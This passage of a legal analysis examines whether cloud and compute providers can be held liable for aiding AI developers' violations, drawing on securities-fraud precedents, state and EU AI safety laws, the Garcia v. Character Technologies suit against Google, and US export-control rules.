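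The Court held that the investors had not relied on anything the suppliers did. In suits over widely traded shares, courts presume that investors relied on public misstatements, because the share price reflects public information. The suppliers' dealings with Charter were not public, so the presumption did not apply. The SEC does not have to prove reliance, and it recovered about $45 million from the two companies, according to GAO.

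In *Janus* (2011), an investment adviser helped write false prospectuses for a group of mutual funds. The Court held, again by five votes to four, that a person "makes" a statement only if they have ultimate authority over it. The funds had that authority, not the adviser, even though every officer of the funds was also the adviser's employee.

*Lorenzo* (2019) slightly widened primary liability again. Francis Lorenzo, an investment banker, emailed prospective investors that a company had $10 million in confirmed assets, though he knew it had recently reported less than $400,000. His boss had supplied the wording, so Lorenzo had not "made" the statement under *Janus*. The Court held that he had still violated the parts of Rule 10b-5 that forbid fraudulent schemes and practices, because he knowingly sent investors false information with intent to defraud them. Justice Thomas objected in dissent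 that this erased much of the distinction between primary violators and helpers.

If a developer lies to investors about its model's safety, a cloud company that only rents it chips is at most a helper, so the investors cannot sue the cloud company under Rule 10b-5. The cloud company may be a primary violator if it knowingly repeats the lie to those investors in order to deceive them.

### SEC v. Apuzzo

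*SEC v. Apuzzo* (2012) shows what substantial assistance means when a regulator sues. Joseph Apuzzo was the chief financial officer of Terex, which made construction equipment. One of its customers, United Rentals, wanted to meet its earnings forecast for 2000. The SEC alleged that the companies carried out the fraud as follows:

1. United Rentals sold used equipment to a General Electric finance company for $25.3 million and leased it back for eight months.
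2. Terex agreed to resell the equipment after the lease and guaranteed the finance company at least 96% of what it had paid. Apuzzo had seen an appraisal showing that the price was too high, so he knew that Terex would probably lose money.
3. United Rentals secretly promised to cover Terex's losses. It therefore still carried the risk of owning the equipment, and accounting rules barred it from counting the sale as revenue.
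4. United Rentals paid the first $5 million of this compensation by buying $20 million of new equipment, for which Apuzzo approved invoices of $25 million.

The companies made a similar deal a year later. The trial court accepted that Apuzzo knew about the fraud, but it dismissed the case because he was not the fraud's proximate cause, meaning a cause direct enough for the law to hold him responsible. The federal appeals court in New York reversed. It explained that private plaintiffs must link the defendant to their loss because they sue for compensation, whereas the SEC sues to deter.

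The court instead used a test from a 1938 criminal case, *United States v. Peoni*. The helper must associate with the venture, take part in it wanting to bring it about, and try by their actions to make it succeed. Apuzzo argued that he had done nothing unusual. The court answered that strong evidence of knowledge lowers the amount of assistance the SEC must prove, because a person who understands how a document will serve a fraud probably signs it to help. Apuzzo had written the secret arrangement into an early draft, but United Rentals deleted it and he signed the revised version. He would not have been liable if he had merely failed to report a fraud he had no duty to report.

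A cloud company would resemble Apuzzo if it knew that a customer was hiding a training run from a regulator and issued invoices that understated the computing it had sold. Accurate invoices for a standard service would be much weaker evidence.

The case arose before the 2010 amendment, and the *Peoni* test is hard to reconcile with recklessness because someone who ignores a risk of fraud does not necessarily want the fraud to succeed. A legislature that copied section 20(e) for AI suppliers would do better to define substantial assistance than to leave courts to reconcile the test with recklessness.

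### Causing a violation, controlling the violator and reporting it

The SEC can sometimes act on proof of negligence. Section 21C of the Exchange Act lets it issue a cease-and-desist order against anyone who causes a violation through an act or omission that they "knew or should have known" would contribute to it. The SEC has generally relied on negligence where the primary violation, such as inaccurate bookkeeping, does not require intent. In AI law, missing the deadline for a safety report might be a comparable violation.

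An order to stop is usually milder than the penalties for aiding and abetting, though Congress also lets the SEC seek fines in proceedings for such an order. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that defendants facing SEC fines for securities fraud have a right to a jury trial, so the agency cannot impose those fines through its own judges.

Under Section 20(a), anyone who controls a violator must pay whatever the violator owes, unless they acted in good faith and did not induce the violation. Both investors and the SEC can sue under this section. An SEC rule defines control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through shares, a contract or other means. For certain claims over new securities, the defense instead requires that the controlling person neither knew the relevant facts nor had reasonable grounds to believe they existed.

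An ordinary cloud contract does not give the provider this kind of power over its customer. But some cloud companies also invest in the developers they supply, and one that appointed directors and could veto a developer's plans would find it harder to deny control.

Auditors have a separate duty to report. Under section 10A, which Congress added in 1995, an auditor who finds signs that a client has broken the law must determine whether a violation is likely. Unless the matter is clearly inconsequential, the auditor must tell management and make sure the board's audit committee knows. The auditor must report to the full board if the violation materially affects the accounts, management fails to correct it, and that failure would justify qualifying the audit opinion or resigning.

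The board then has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice. If the copy does not arrive, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC, even if it resigns. Investors cannot sue the auditor over the findings in that report. Section 10A therefore imposes on auditors the duty to act that was missing in *Apuzzo*'s example of a person who stays silent.

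### Cisco v. Doe

The Supreme Court has also applied the silence rule outside securities law. In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), the defendant was a supplier accused of far more active help than Central Bank had given.

Justice Sotomayor's dissent sets out the allegations against Cisco. The Chinese Communist Party wanted a national surveillance system, the Golden Shield, to track members of Falun Gong, but Chinese engineers lacked the expertise to build it. Cisco's chief executive met China's president and supported the project's aims. Cisco described Falun Gong as "viruses" in company files and promised in marketing material to tailor its technology to the campaign against the movement. It began submitting designs in 2001, and its engineers in California later upgraded and expanded the system. If true, these facts would have been strong evidence of the culpable participation that the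 plaintiffs in *Taamneh* could not show.

The majority rejected the claims without needing to consider how much Cisco had helped. The vote was six to three on the claims under the 1789 law, the Alien Tort Statute, though the majority left in place the assumption that plaintiffs can sue over three offenses recognized in the eighteenth century, including piracy. The vote was eight to one on the claim under the Torture Victim Protection Act, which allows suits against anyone who "subjects" another person to torture. Justice Barrett, relying on *Central Bank*, wrote that "subjects" implies a causal connection between torturer and victim, whereas aiding and abetting also covers people one or more steps removed.

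Justice Sotomayor dissented alone on the torture statute. She argued that a company that equips a torture chamber "subjects" people to torture in the ordinary sense, and that the statute in *Central Bank* had narrower language. She accused the majority of adopting a "magic-words test" and quoted an earlier opinion in which Justice Barrett herself had discussed the "clarity tax" that such rules impose on Congress. Justices Kagan and Jackson joined her dissent on the Alien Tort Statute, in which she accused the Court of overruling a 2004 precedent without admitting it. She did not think the number of suits justified this, citing a study that found only 300 had been filed under the statute by 2022.

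White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* (2026) concludes that aiding-and-abetting liability is a choice for Congress and that courts may not infer it. General statutory wording is unlikely to be enough, since the Court refused to read such liability into the phrase "directly or indirectly" in 1994 and the word "subjects" in 2026. In *Supreme Court Further Limits Liability Under the ATS and TVPA*, another law firm, Jenner & Block, expects plaintiffs to try state tort law and foreign law instead.

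### What did the loss of private suits do?

There is little evidence on whether fraud increased after *Central Bank*. The GAO study sets out the arguments for and against restoring private suits but does not measure an effect. Measuring one would be difficult because Congress made private securities suits in general harder to bring in 1995. Any change in fraud after that could have come from either the decision or the statute.

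The evidence is clearer that private suits have compensated investors more than the SEC has. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, investors recovered $7.3 billion in private suits, while the SEC recovered $440 million from those who had aided the fraud. Coffee attributes the $7.3 billion mainly to investment banks, and adds that banks and other helpers paid about $6.5 billion to investors in WorldCom, a telecommunications company. From 2002 to February 2010, the SEC distributed $6.9 billion to victims across all its cases, less than Enron's investors alone recovered in private suits.

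These settlements are evidence of how much helpers may pay when investors have a plausible claim against them. They came after *Central Bank*, so they do not show what investors lost because of that decision. In Enron, investors had sued on the scheme theory that the Court later rejected in *Stoneridge*, and the defendants who had not settled escaped liability.

Coffee also describes a case in which investors had no such claim. A law firm had apparently taken part in 17 rounds of loans that hid debts from the books of Refco, a financial company. A jury convicted one of the firm's partners of securities fraud, but a federal judge held that *Central Bank* and later decisions required him to dismiss the investors' suit against the firm. He called it "perhaps dismaying" that participants in a fraud were not liable to its victims, and suggested that Congress might reconsider.

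Supporters of private suits against helpers argue that the SEC has too little money and staff to pursue them all. Coffee adds that a helper is easier to deter than the main violator because it usually earns only a fee. He also says he knows of no evidence that liability for aiding fraud bankrupted many firms before 1994. Opponents told GAO that defendants often settle weak cases to avoid the cost of fighting them, and that a new right to sue would expose ordinary suppliers to lawsuits even when they have no direct connection to the securities markets. In December 2010 SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, argued that broad theories of liability gave no consistent way to identify what conduct was forbidden.

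That last objection is strong for cloud companies, which sell the same service to thousands of customers, but weaker for a supplier that arranges sham payments, as the suppliers in *Stoneridge* allegedly did. The evidence that private suits compensate victims is stronger than the evidence that they prevent violations.

### What could a law for AI suppliers copy?

The simplest feature of securities law to copy is an express aiding-and-abetting clause that specifies who may enforce it. Without one, even a federal regulator might lack the power to pursue an AI developer's suppliers, just as after 1994 the SEC might have lacked the power to pursue those who aided a fraud. A clause that only the regulator can enforce would suit late or misleading safety reports, which often leave no identifiable victim. It would do less for people injured by an AI product, who need compensation.

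Wording that Coffee suggested for section 20(e) would also help to limit such a clause. It would cover assistance "enabling" another person to violate the law, but not help with an unrelated matter. Renting chips to a developer that lied about a safety test would therefore usually fall outside the clause.

A version of section 21C would let a regulator impose a milder remedy on weaker proof. The regulator could order a compute provider to stop serving a noncompliant developer without first proving that the provider had been reckless. Such an order would matter most during a training run, when cutting off service can still prevent the violation. The provider would need a quick way to challenge the order, since a mistaken one could halt a lawful customer's work.

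Section 10A would be harder to adapt. Auditors examine a client's records and must look for certain illegal acts, whereas cloud companies do not normally inspect their customers' code or data. An AI version could require a provider to report only signs of a violation it comes across in its ordinary business. Section 10A's protection from suits over such reports would also be worth copying, because a provider might otherwise fear that its customer would sue for breach of confidence. Warning the customer first, as an auditor does, could be a mistake if the customer is a front for a foreign military laboratory, which might then move its work elsewhere.

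Control-person liability could apply to suppliers that also have power over a developer's management. The good-faith defense would give them a reason to supervise the developer, but might also encourage them to give up board seats and vetoes they could have used to prevent a violation.

If a legislature allowed private suits, it could also limit damages. Coffee proposed a ceiling based on a company's income, net worth or market value, with a maximum of $50 million. He wanted to deter accounting firms and other helpers without bankrupting them. The largest cloud companies could easily pay $50 million, so a ceiling for them would have to be much higher to deter them.

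## Can a provider be liable today under AI safety laws or tort law?

The AI safety laws of California, New York and the European Union put their duties on AI developers. US securities law expressly lets the SEC sue those who help a securities fraud, but these laws have no similar clause for those who help a developer break the rules. Only public authorities can seek or impose the fines, so people injured by an AI product must turn to tort law for compensation from a developer's supplier. The main example so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal judge in Florida let claims against Google proceed partly because it had supplied computing power.

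### Who has duties under the AI safety laws?

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Frontier developers, with more for large ones | Frontier developers, with more for large ones | Companies that put a general-purpose model on the EU market, with more for the most capable models |
| Who faces the main fines | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | The same companies |
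| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

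SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. The developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework. The civil penalty applies only to large developers, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

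A plaintiff would have a weak argument that a compute provider has also "trained" a model because its processors carry out the training. The definition of a frontier developer covers a person who "has used, or intends to use" the computing power, which describes the provider's customer. New York's definition is nearly identical, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) concludes that companies that only host, license or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers.

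A cloud company that controls a small developer is its affiliate, so the cloud company's revenue could make the developer count as large and expose it to fines. The developer, not the cloud company, would pay the fines. An investor without control would not count as an affiliate.

The penalty for failing to file an ownership statement in New York is better read as covering only developers, although its wording is broader. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large frontier developers to file a statement naming their owners and contacts before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and it penalizes "any person" who does these things without one. The Act defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so "any person" arguably includes a cloud company that resells access to a developer's model. But the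 penalty clause refers to statements "required by this section", and the section requires them only from developers. Even if the clause did cover cloud companies, the fine would be trivial for a large one, at $1,000 a day according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered suppliers directly. According to LegiPlex's summary of an earlier draft, it would have required operators of computing clusters to assess customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model.

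The state laws may still affect suppliers indirectly. New York's Act preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, so a developer that is sued might blame its cloud company. New York will also publish a list of the large developers that have filed statements. If a cloud company's biggest AI customer is missing from the list, that is a warning sign that the customer is not complying. Incident reports are less likely to alert a supplier, because both states exempt them from public-records laws.

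The EU AI Act uses "provider" for a company that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A company that only rents out processors is not a provider in this sense. The Commission can fine providers for negligent as well as intentional violations. Article 53 requires providers to give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. A model provider that withheld this information would be directly liable for doing so, but not for a customer's own violation.

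The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, come closest to covering other suppliers. Under Article 25, a company that supplies services or components for such a system must agree in writing to give the system's maker the information and technical access needed to comply with the Act. The Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone many of the high-risk rules. Even when they apply, Article 25 does not require suppliers to stop serving customers that don't comply.

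### Would the federal bills change this?

President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the California and New York laws could be prime targets. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but Congress can override state law.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would override some state laws by barring states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers over catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). States could still enforce general laws that do not target developers (PolicyRisk, *HR9925*), so ordinary tort claims against suppliers would probably survive. A state law requiring compute providers to screen customers might also survive, since its duties would not fall on developers.

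The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders suspending or limiting work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Violations would carry civil fines of up to $10 million a day, and willful violations would be crimes. The criminal provision is aimed at developers, but the general federal statute on aiding a crime would also apply, so prosecutors could charge a cloud company that intentionally helped a developer defy an order.

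Sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). If Congress does not pass the bill by early January, when the current session ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) says that Democrats are set to control both chambers from then on and that a federal standard could follow.

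Other drafts would give developers broader duties. Senate negotiators want to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A House Democrat has proposed making it easier for injured people to sue developers for damages (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Under the Supreme Court's approach in *Cisco*, a new federal right to sue developers would not extend to those who help them unless Congress said so. If Congress also overrode state tort law, victims could have fewer claims against suppliers than they do now.

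### Google's alleged role in Garcia

In April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI, an app for talking with AI characters. He became deeply attached to one of the characters and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out the plaintiff's allegations, which the judge had to treat as true at that stage. Character Technologies' founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had built a conversational model called LaMDA as engineers at Google. In 2021 they wanted to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's words. The founders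 left in November 2021 and launched Character.AI about a year later, allegedly using a model they had first built at Google.

In May 2023 Google agreed to supply the company with cloud services, including the specialized processors that ran its model. In return Google received a convertible note, a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. In August 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that gave it a license to the company's model, and rehired both founders.

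Google was therefore a supplier, an investor and a former employer, and allegedly the source of the technology. The 2024 deal came about five months after Setzer died, so it cannot have contributed to his death. At most it is evidence of how close the companies had been. For an ordinary cloud company, the most relevant assistance is the computing power Google supplied in the nine months between the cloud agreement and his death.

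### How the judge applied the three elements

In May 2025, Judge Conway denied Google's request to dismiss Megan Garcia's aiding-and-abetting claim. Under Florida law, Garcia had to allege that Character Technologies committed a violation, that Google knew about it, and that Google substantially assisted it.

The alleged violation was distributing a defective product. Google argued that nobody can aid and abet this kind of wrong, because a manufacturer may be strictly liable for a defect it does not know about. Judge Conway disagreed, reasoning that a plaintiff can still try to prove that a helper knew of the defect, even though the manufacturer's liability does not depend on knowledge. Under Google's argument, victims of dangerous AI products would often have no violation on which to base a claim against a supplier.

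The judge also let Megan Garcia proceed with a negligence claim based on an alleged breach of a Florida statute that protects minors online. A plaintiff might similarly argue that a developer's breach of SB 53 was negligent, since SB 53 preserves remedies under other law. The breach could then be the primary violation in a claim against the developer's cloud company, but only if it caused the plaintiff's injury, and a missed reporting deadline usually wouldn't cause one.

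For the second element, Florida law requires actual knowledge, so negligence or recklessness in failing to know is not enough. The judge cited a case in which a bank was not liable even though it had disregarded red flags, such as unusual activity on a customer's account. In another case, *Perlman v. Wells Fargo*, the plaintiff alleged that the bank's fraud investigator had examined a customer's accounts and quickly concluded that something unusual was going on. The appeals court held that those allegations could support an inference of actual knowledge.

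Judge Conway thought Google's internal reports on LaMDA were more like the investigation in *Perlman*. If Character Technologies had built its product on the same model, Google could have known that the product had the same defects. Few cloud companies would have comparable evidence, since they do not usually research the dangers of a customer's model, though a company that tested a customer's model before listing it in an online marketplace might.

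The judge used the six factors from *Halberstam* to decide whether Google's assistance was substantial. Megan Garcia had alleged that Character.AI "wouldn't be a product" without Google's processors. She also stressed how long Google had helped Character.AI and how close the companies were.

Florida law does not treat routine business services as substantial assistance, and Google compared its role to Twitter's in *Taamneh*. The judge distinguished Twitter, which was open to the general public, from Google, whose services only highly sophisticated customers could obtain. The judge also noted that Google had allegedly adapted its services to Character Technologies' specific needs, whereas Twitter had treated ISIS like any other user. Most contracts for frontier training clusters would likewise provide tailored services to highly sophisticated customers.

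### Objections to the cloud-service reasoning

NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025), two technology trade groups, asked the judge in June 2025 to let Google appeal immediately. NetChoice's members include Google. The groups argued that the supposed customization was ordinary because Character Technologies had chosen and configured tools from Google's public catalog, as any business customer does. They warned that the judge's reasoning could also expose Microsoft, Oracle, and companies that process payments or deliver web pages.

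The warning is somewhat exaggerated, because adapting a service was only one part of the claim. Megan Garcia also had to allege that Google actually knew of the defect, and a payment company would rarely have such knowledge. But the trade groups' concern has some merit, because *Taamneh* requires culpable participation in the customer's wrong, and adapting a service to a customer does not in itself meet that requirement.

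In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman objects to the finding on knowledge. The warnings dated from 2021, and he points out that Google or Character Technologies may have fixed the problem before the product reached Setzer. The judge could not consider evidence of such changes when deciding whether to dismiss the suit. Goldman also thinks evidence about how Google actually provided its cloud services could have changed the result.

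Goldman's objection about timing is persuasive. A company can know that people may read too much into a chatbot's words without knowing that a particular app, released later by another company, is unsafe for children. The allegations were enough to let the plaintiff look for better evidence, but 2021 reports alone would have been a weak basis for a verdict.

### Can a supplier be liable as the maker of a component?

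Megan Garcia's second theory did not depend on what Google knew. Under Florida law, a company that makes a component is liable if the component is defective and causes the harm. Even if the component is sound, the company may be liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product and the integration made that product defective.

Megan Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development. Judge Conway said it would not have been enough if Character Technologies had only copied technology that Google had made public. She treated the cloud partnership as support for the claim that Google had helped integrate its models into the app. She distinguished a case in which the court did not consider it substantial participation for a car-seat maker to design seats together with the car company Saturn.

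Goldman worries that any company that lets others build on its model could become strictly liable for the results. He expects such a rule to push model makers to keep their models for their own products, which would leave fewer competitors. The order does not go quite that far. If the model is sound, the plaintiff must show that its maker took a substantial part in integrating it into the customer's product, and providing access through a standard interface probably would not qualify. If the model is defective, its maker could be liable even if it took no part in the customer's design.

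The theory is less of a threat to a company that supplies only computing power, because its processors do not make a chatbot manipulative and it has no model to integrate. In *Garcia*, the cloud services mattered to this theory because Google had allegedly also supplied the underlying technology.

The EU is moving in a similar direction with its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. The directive treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable for damage along with the manufacturer of the finished product. A component can be a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions. A cloud company could therefore be liable if, for example, a fault in its service disabled a chatbot's safety filter, but not merely because a dangerous chatbot ran on its servers.

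### Settlement and later suits

A defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains. In July 2025, Judge Conway denied Google and Character Technologies permission for an immediate appeal. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she reasoned that the case would continue even if the companies won the appeal, and that the appeals court would have to analyze the factual allegations instead of deciding a purely legal question.

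In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Megan Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas who had brought similar suits. No appeals court reviewed the order, and no jury decided whether Google knew of a defect. Other courts are not bound by a trial judge's order and will follow it only if they find it convincing.

In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams brought a different kind of claim against a supplier, suing OpenAI and Microsoft in California state court. Adams's son had killed her and then himself, and the estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions. Microsoft was an investor in OpenAI and a major supplier of its computing power. The estate also alleges that Microsoft approved the release of a more dangerous version of ChatGPT in 2024 even though it knew OpenAI had cut safety testing short.

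If the estate can prove this, it will have better evidence of knowledge than Megan Garcia had, because the alleged knowledge concerns the released product rather than a predecessor. It will also rely less on the argument that renting out processors is substantial assistance, since approving a release is an act directed at the product. An investor that reviews a developer's safety decisions may prevent some violations, but it also gives plaintiffs this kind of claim if it approves a wrong decision.

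### Does the reasoning survive Cox?

Judge Conway issued her order two weeks before the Supreme Court decided *Smith & Wesson* and ten months before it decided *Cox*. Neither decision overrules her order, because the claim against Google arose under Florida tort law, and a Florida appeals court has cited *Halberstam* with approval.

If a court adopted the test in *Cox*, the cloud-service reasoning would fail it. Google was not alleged to have encouraged Character Technologies to release a defective product, and it had refused to release a similar one itself. Its processors also had many lawful uses, no matter how closely Google adapted them to the customer.

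*Smith & Wesson* is easier to distinguish, because Megan Garcia, unlike Mexico, could identify the violator. Even so, Google could have cited Justice Kagan's remark about sales to known rogue dealers. Judge Conway had also accepted that a defendant's "inaction" can be substantial assistance, a position that is hard to reconcile with *Smith & Wesson*.

After these decisions, a similar claim would be strongest against a supplier that knew a customer's current product had a specific defect and helped release it. A claim based mainly on a custom cluster and old warnings about a related model would be much weaker.

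The component theory is less vulnerable to *Cox*, which concerns only secondary liability, because it holds a company directly liable for what it makes. It requires neither encouragement nor knowledge, so a model provider could be liable for a defect it never noticed. Model providers therefore face more risk from this theory than compute providers do.

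## How does export-control law reach those who supply computing power?

Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), whether a company needs a license to send American goods, software or technology abroad depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues and enforces the regulations. Exporters need a license to send advanced AI chips to China or any other country in Country Group D:5, a list of countries under a US arms embargo.

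Unlike the AI safety laws of California and New York, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) expressly forbid helping someone else violate them. Until November 2026, however, renting chips to a Chinese company over the internet usually did not count as an export, so there was often no violation for a supplier to assist.

### Helping with an export violation

Section 764.2(b) forbids anyone to "cause or aid, abet, counsel, command, induce, procure, permit, or approve" a violation, according to BIS's *Part 764*. It does not require the help to be substantial, and "permit" and "approve" could cover a manager who only signs off on a shipment. It also does not mention knowledge, so BIS could try to penalize a supplier that unknowingly caused a violation, for example by giving a customer the wrong export classification for a server. The case for liability without knowledge is weaker for aiding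 and abetting, because courts have long understood those words to require some awareness of the wrong.

Section 764.2(e) bars people from buying, storing, using, selling, financing, transporting or servicing an item if they know that someone else has broken the export rules in connection with it, or is about to. General Prohibition Ten, in section 736.2(b)(10), repeats this ban. BIS's *§ 764.7 Activities involving items that may have been illegally exported* makes clear that the ban binds foreign third parties as well as Americans.

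Suppose a distributor claims that a batch of Nvidia servers will stay in Singapore, then sends them without a license to a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia. The distributor is the primary violator. A landlord that stores the servers, a lender that finances them, a repair company that services them, and a cloud company that uses them to serve its own customers also violate section 764.2(e) if they know about the illegal shipment, even if they had no part in it.

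Section 764.2(e) goes further than ordinary criminal aiding and abetting, which does not cover someone who learns of a crime only after it is over. A cloud company that discovers months later that its chips arrived illegally has to stop using them or ask BIS for permission to continue. But the section applies only to knowledge of an export violation, so a cloud company does not break it by serving a developer that it knows has misled a state regulator about a safety test.

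### Support for weapons and military intelligence

Section 744.6 applies only to "US persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents, American companies, and anyone in the United States. They need a license to support certain nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons programs, or military intelligence in China, Russia and several other countries. *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of U.S. persons*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), defines support to include performing any contract or service "you know may assist or benefit" one of these uses.

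An American cloud company that knowingly rents chips in Virginia to a Chinese military-intelligence agency itself violates export-control law, even if no item crosses a border and nobody else breaks the law. The "may assist" test is also looser than substantial assistance, since the Bureau of Industry and Security does not have to show that the processors made much difference to the Chinese agency's work.

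BIS reviews license applications to support military intelligence under a presumption of denial. It can also notify a company that it needs a license for an activity that could involve support for any of the listed uses. An official may give this notice orally but must confirm it in writing within two working days. This power could be especially useful when a customer hides its identity, because once BIS tells the provider who the customer is, the provider can no longer claim ignorance.

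Section 744.6 does not cover most of China's AI industry. It restricts help for military intelligence, which means only the intelligence and reconnaissance organizations of a country's armed forces, so it does not cover a company that trains a shopping assistant. It also restricts help for Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but that mainly affects equipment makers and engineers.

### What counts as knowledge?

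Section 772.1 defines knowledge to include positive knowledge that something is true or substantially certain to happen, and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence", as the law blog Compliance & Enforcement quotes it. BIS can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or willful avoidance of facts. The same definition applies where the EAR use phrases such as "reason to know".

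This standard is easier to meet than willful blindness under *Global-Tech*, because awareness of a high probability is enough and deliberate avoidance is only one way to prove that awareness. It is still harder to meet than recklessness, which does not require a high probability.

For example, a cloud company may learn that a new customer in Singapore has the same directors as a Chinese military-intelligence contractor, pays from the contractor's bank account and wants its invoices sent to the contractor's address. If the company serves the customer anyway, BIS could infer that it knew it was serving the contractor, even if it never deliberately avoided finding out. A single payment from a Chinese bank would be much weaker evidence.

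According to Compliance & Enforcement, the EAR has used the high-probability test since 1996, and the US law against foreign bribery has used it since 1988. In 2004 the Department of Commerce proposed a stricter definition of knowledge, based on what a reasonable person would have known. The proposal would have replaced "high probability" with "more likely than not" and offered a safe harbor to companies that followed certain steps. The department never adopted it, so an exporter that is merely careless about its customer still does not have knowledge under the EAR.

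### Red flags and self-blinding

BIS publishes know-your-customer guidance to help companies apply the definition. It asks them to do the following:

1. Look for red flags that suggest an improper use, user or destination.
2. If there is a red flag, find out the real use, user and destination before going on.
3. Avoid "self-blinding", which means cutting off information that would normally reach the company. A manager may not, for example, tell sales staff to discourage customers from explaining what they want a product for.
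4. Reassess the deal after the inquiry. If the red flag remains, drop the deal or take it to BIS.

BIS says the guidance "does not change or interpret the EAR", so ignoring it is not in itself a violation. But if a company sees a red flag and does nothing, BIS can use that as evidence of conscious disregard.

Despite its name, the guidance does not create a full know-your-customer duty. A company may generally accept what its customer tells it unless there is a red flag or a specific rule applies. The ban on self-blinding therefore only partly addresses the worry that a company creates evidence against itself by screening customers. A cloud company may not throw away ownership papers that a customer sends, but it does not have to ask for them if nothing looks wrong.

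### Civil and criminal penalties

BIS can impose civil penalties for a violation under a rule that does not mention the violator's state of mind. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a federal appeals court held that the government may impose them without proving knowledge. An exporter that ships controlled chips without a license because of a clerical mistake can still owe a penalty. But where the ban itself requires knowledge, as in sections 764.2(e) and 744.6, BIS must prove it even in a civil case.

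The maximum civil penalty is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater. A company that illegally exported $500 million in servers could owe $1 billion. BIS can also deny a company export privileges, which may stop it from sending or receiving items subject to the EAR. A foreign cloud company that depends on American chips might fear losing these privileges more than a fine.

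Criminal penalties generally require willfulness, which generally means the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which rule it broke. The maximum is a $1 million fine and, for individuals, 20 years in prison. The criminal provision, however, puts the word "willfully" before committing, attempting and conspiring but not before aiding and abetting. Prosecutors would probably still have to prove the intent that *Rosemond* requires of anyone who aids a crime.

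A company that reports its own violation can expect a lower civil penalty. BIS treats a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as a reason to increase the penalty. A compute provider therefore has some incentive to look into its past dealings with a suspicious customer, although BIS can still refer a disclosed case to prosecutors.

### Why has renting a chip not counted as exporting it?

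Under the EAR, a company exports an item by shipping or transmitting it out of the United States. When a developer in Beijing rents a chip in Malaysia, the chip stays there and the developer receives only the results of the computing. BIS reasoned in a 2009 advisory opinion that a company selling computing capacity provides a service and does not send its customer an item. Sending controlled software or technical data over the same connection can still be an export.

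This greatly weakened the rules against helping with violations, because a landlord or lender that knew about the rental had not helped with a violation if the rental itself broke no rule. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, told Congress that China could therefore "access our tech through the cloud", according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

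Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, wherever they are. BIS confirmed this on May 31, 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered*, 2026). But a subsidiary in Malaysia that could not buy the chips without a license could still rent the same chips from an independent data center there.

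The AI Diffusion Rule had made exporters unsure of the requirement. The Biden administration issued the rule in January 2025 to require licenses for certain advanced chips worldwide. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. According to Holland & Knight, BIS had not issued a replacement by June 2026.

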